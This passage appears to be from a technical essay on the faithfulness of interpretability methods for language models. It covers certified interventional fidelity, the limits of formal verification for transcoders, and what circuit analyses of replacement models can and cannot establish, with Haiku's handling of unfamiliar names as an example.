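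*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives statistical guarantees that an explanation matches a network under interventions, but only on average over a chosen distribution. The guarantee covers mild changes if the interventions swap each internal coordinate with probability 0.1, and larger changes if the probability is 0.5. An explanation can meet either guarantee and still have rare but severe mismatches with the network, so the word "certified" can mislead.

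In principle, a verifier could compare one MLP with its transcoder over a small region, as Hadad and colleagues did with circuits. Size would probably be an obstacle, since the leading verifier failed on many problems for image transformers with 70,000 parameters. Text also has no natural equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, so the region would have to consist of hidden activations, and somebody would have to justify its size. An ordinary verifier needs the weights, so it can't make this comparison for a closed model.

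The developers don't claim to have such a proof, but they argue that their method is useful without one. Ameisen and colleagues judge it by how often it produces valid hypotheses about the original model, and they found mechanisms they could confirm despite the error terms and imperfect feature names. A mechanism confirmed in the original model is still a valid finding if the replacement is unfaithful, just as a counterexample found in a surrogate counts once it also works in the original. Olah sets a stricter standard, writing that failing to capture the real mechanisms "cuts at the heart of everything we hope for" in this research, although success is probably a matter of degree.

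The argument is convincing for claims that a mechanism exists and affects a particular answer. It doesn't extend to claims that a model has no other mechanism, for example that nothing except the sum's digits influences the answer, because an error term or a fixed attention pattern could contain an exception. The standard analysis also shows only active features, so it can miss mechanisms that work by turning features off. For example, Haiku suppresses its "can't answer" features when it recognises a name, which helps explain why it sometimes invents facts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".
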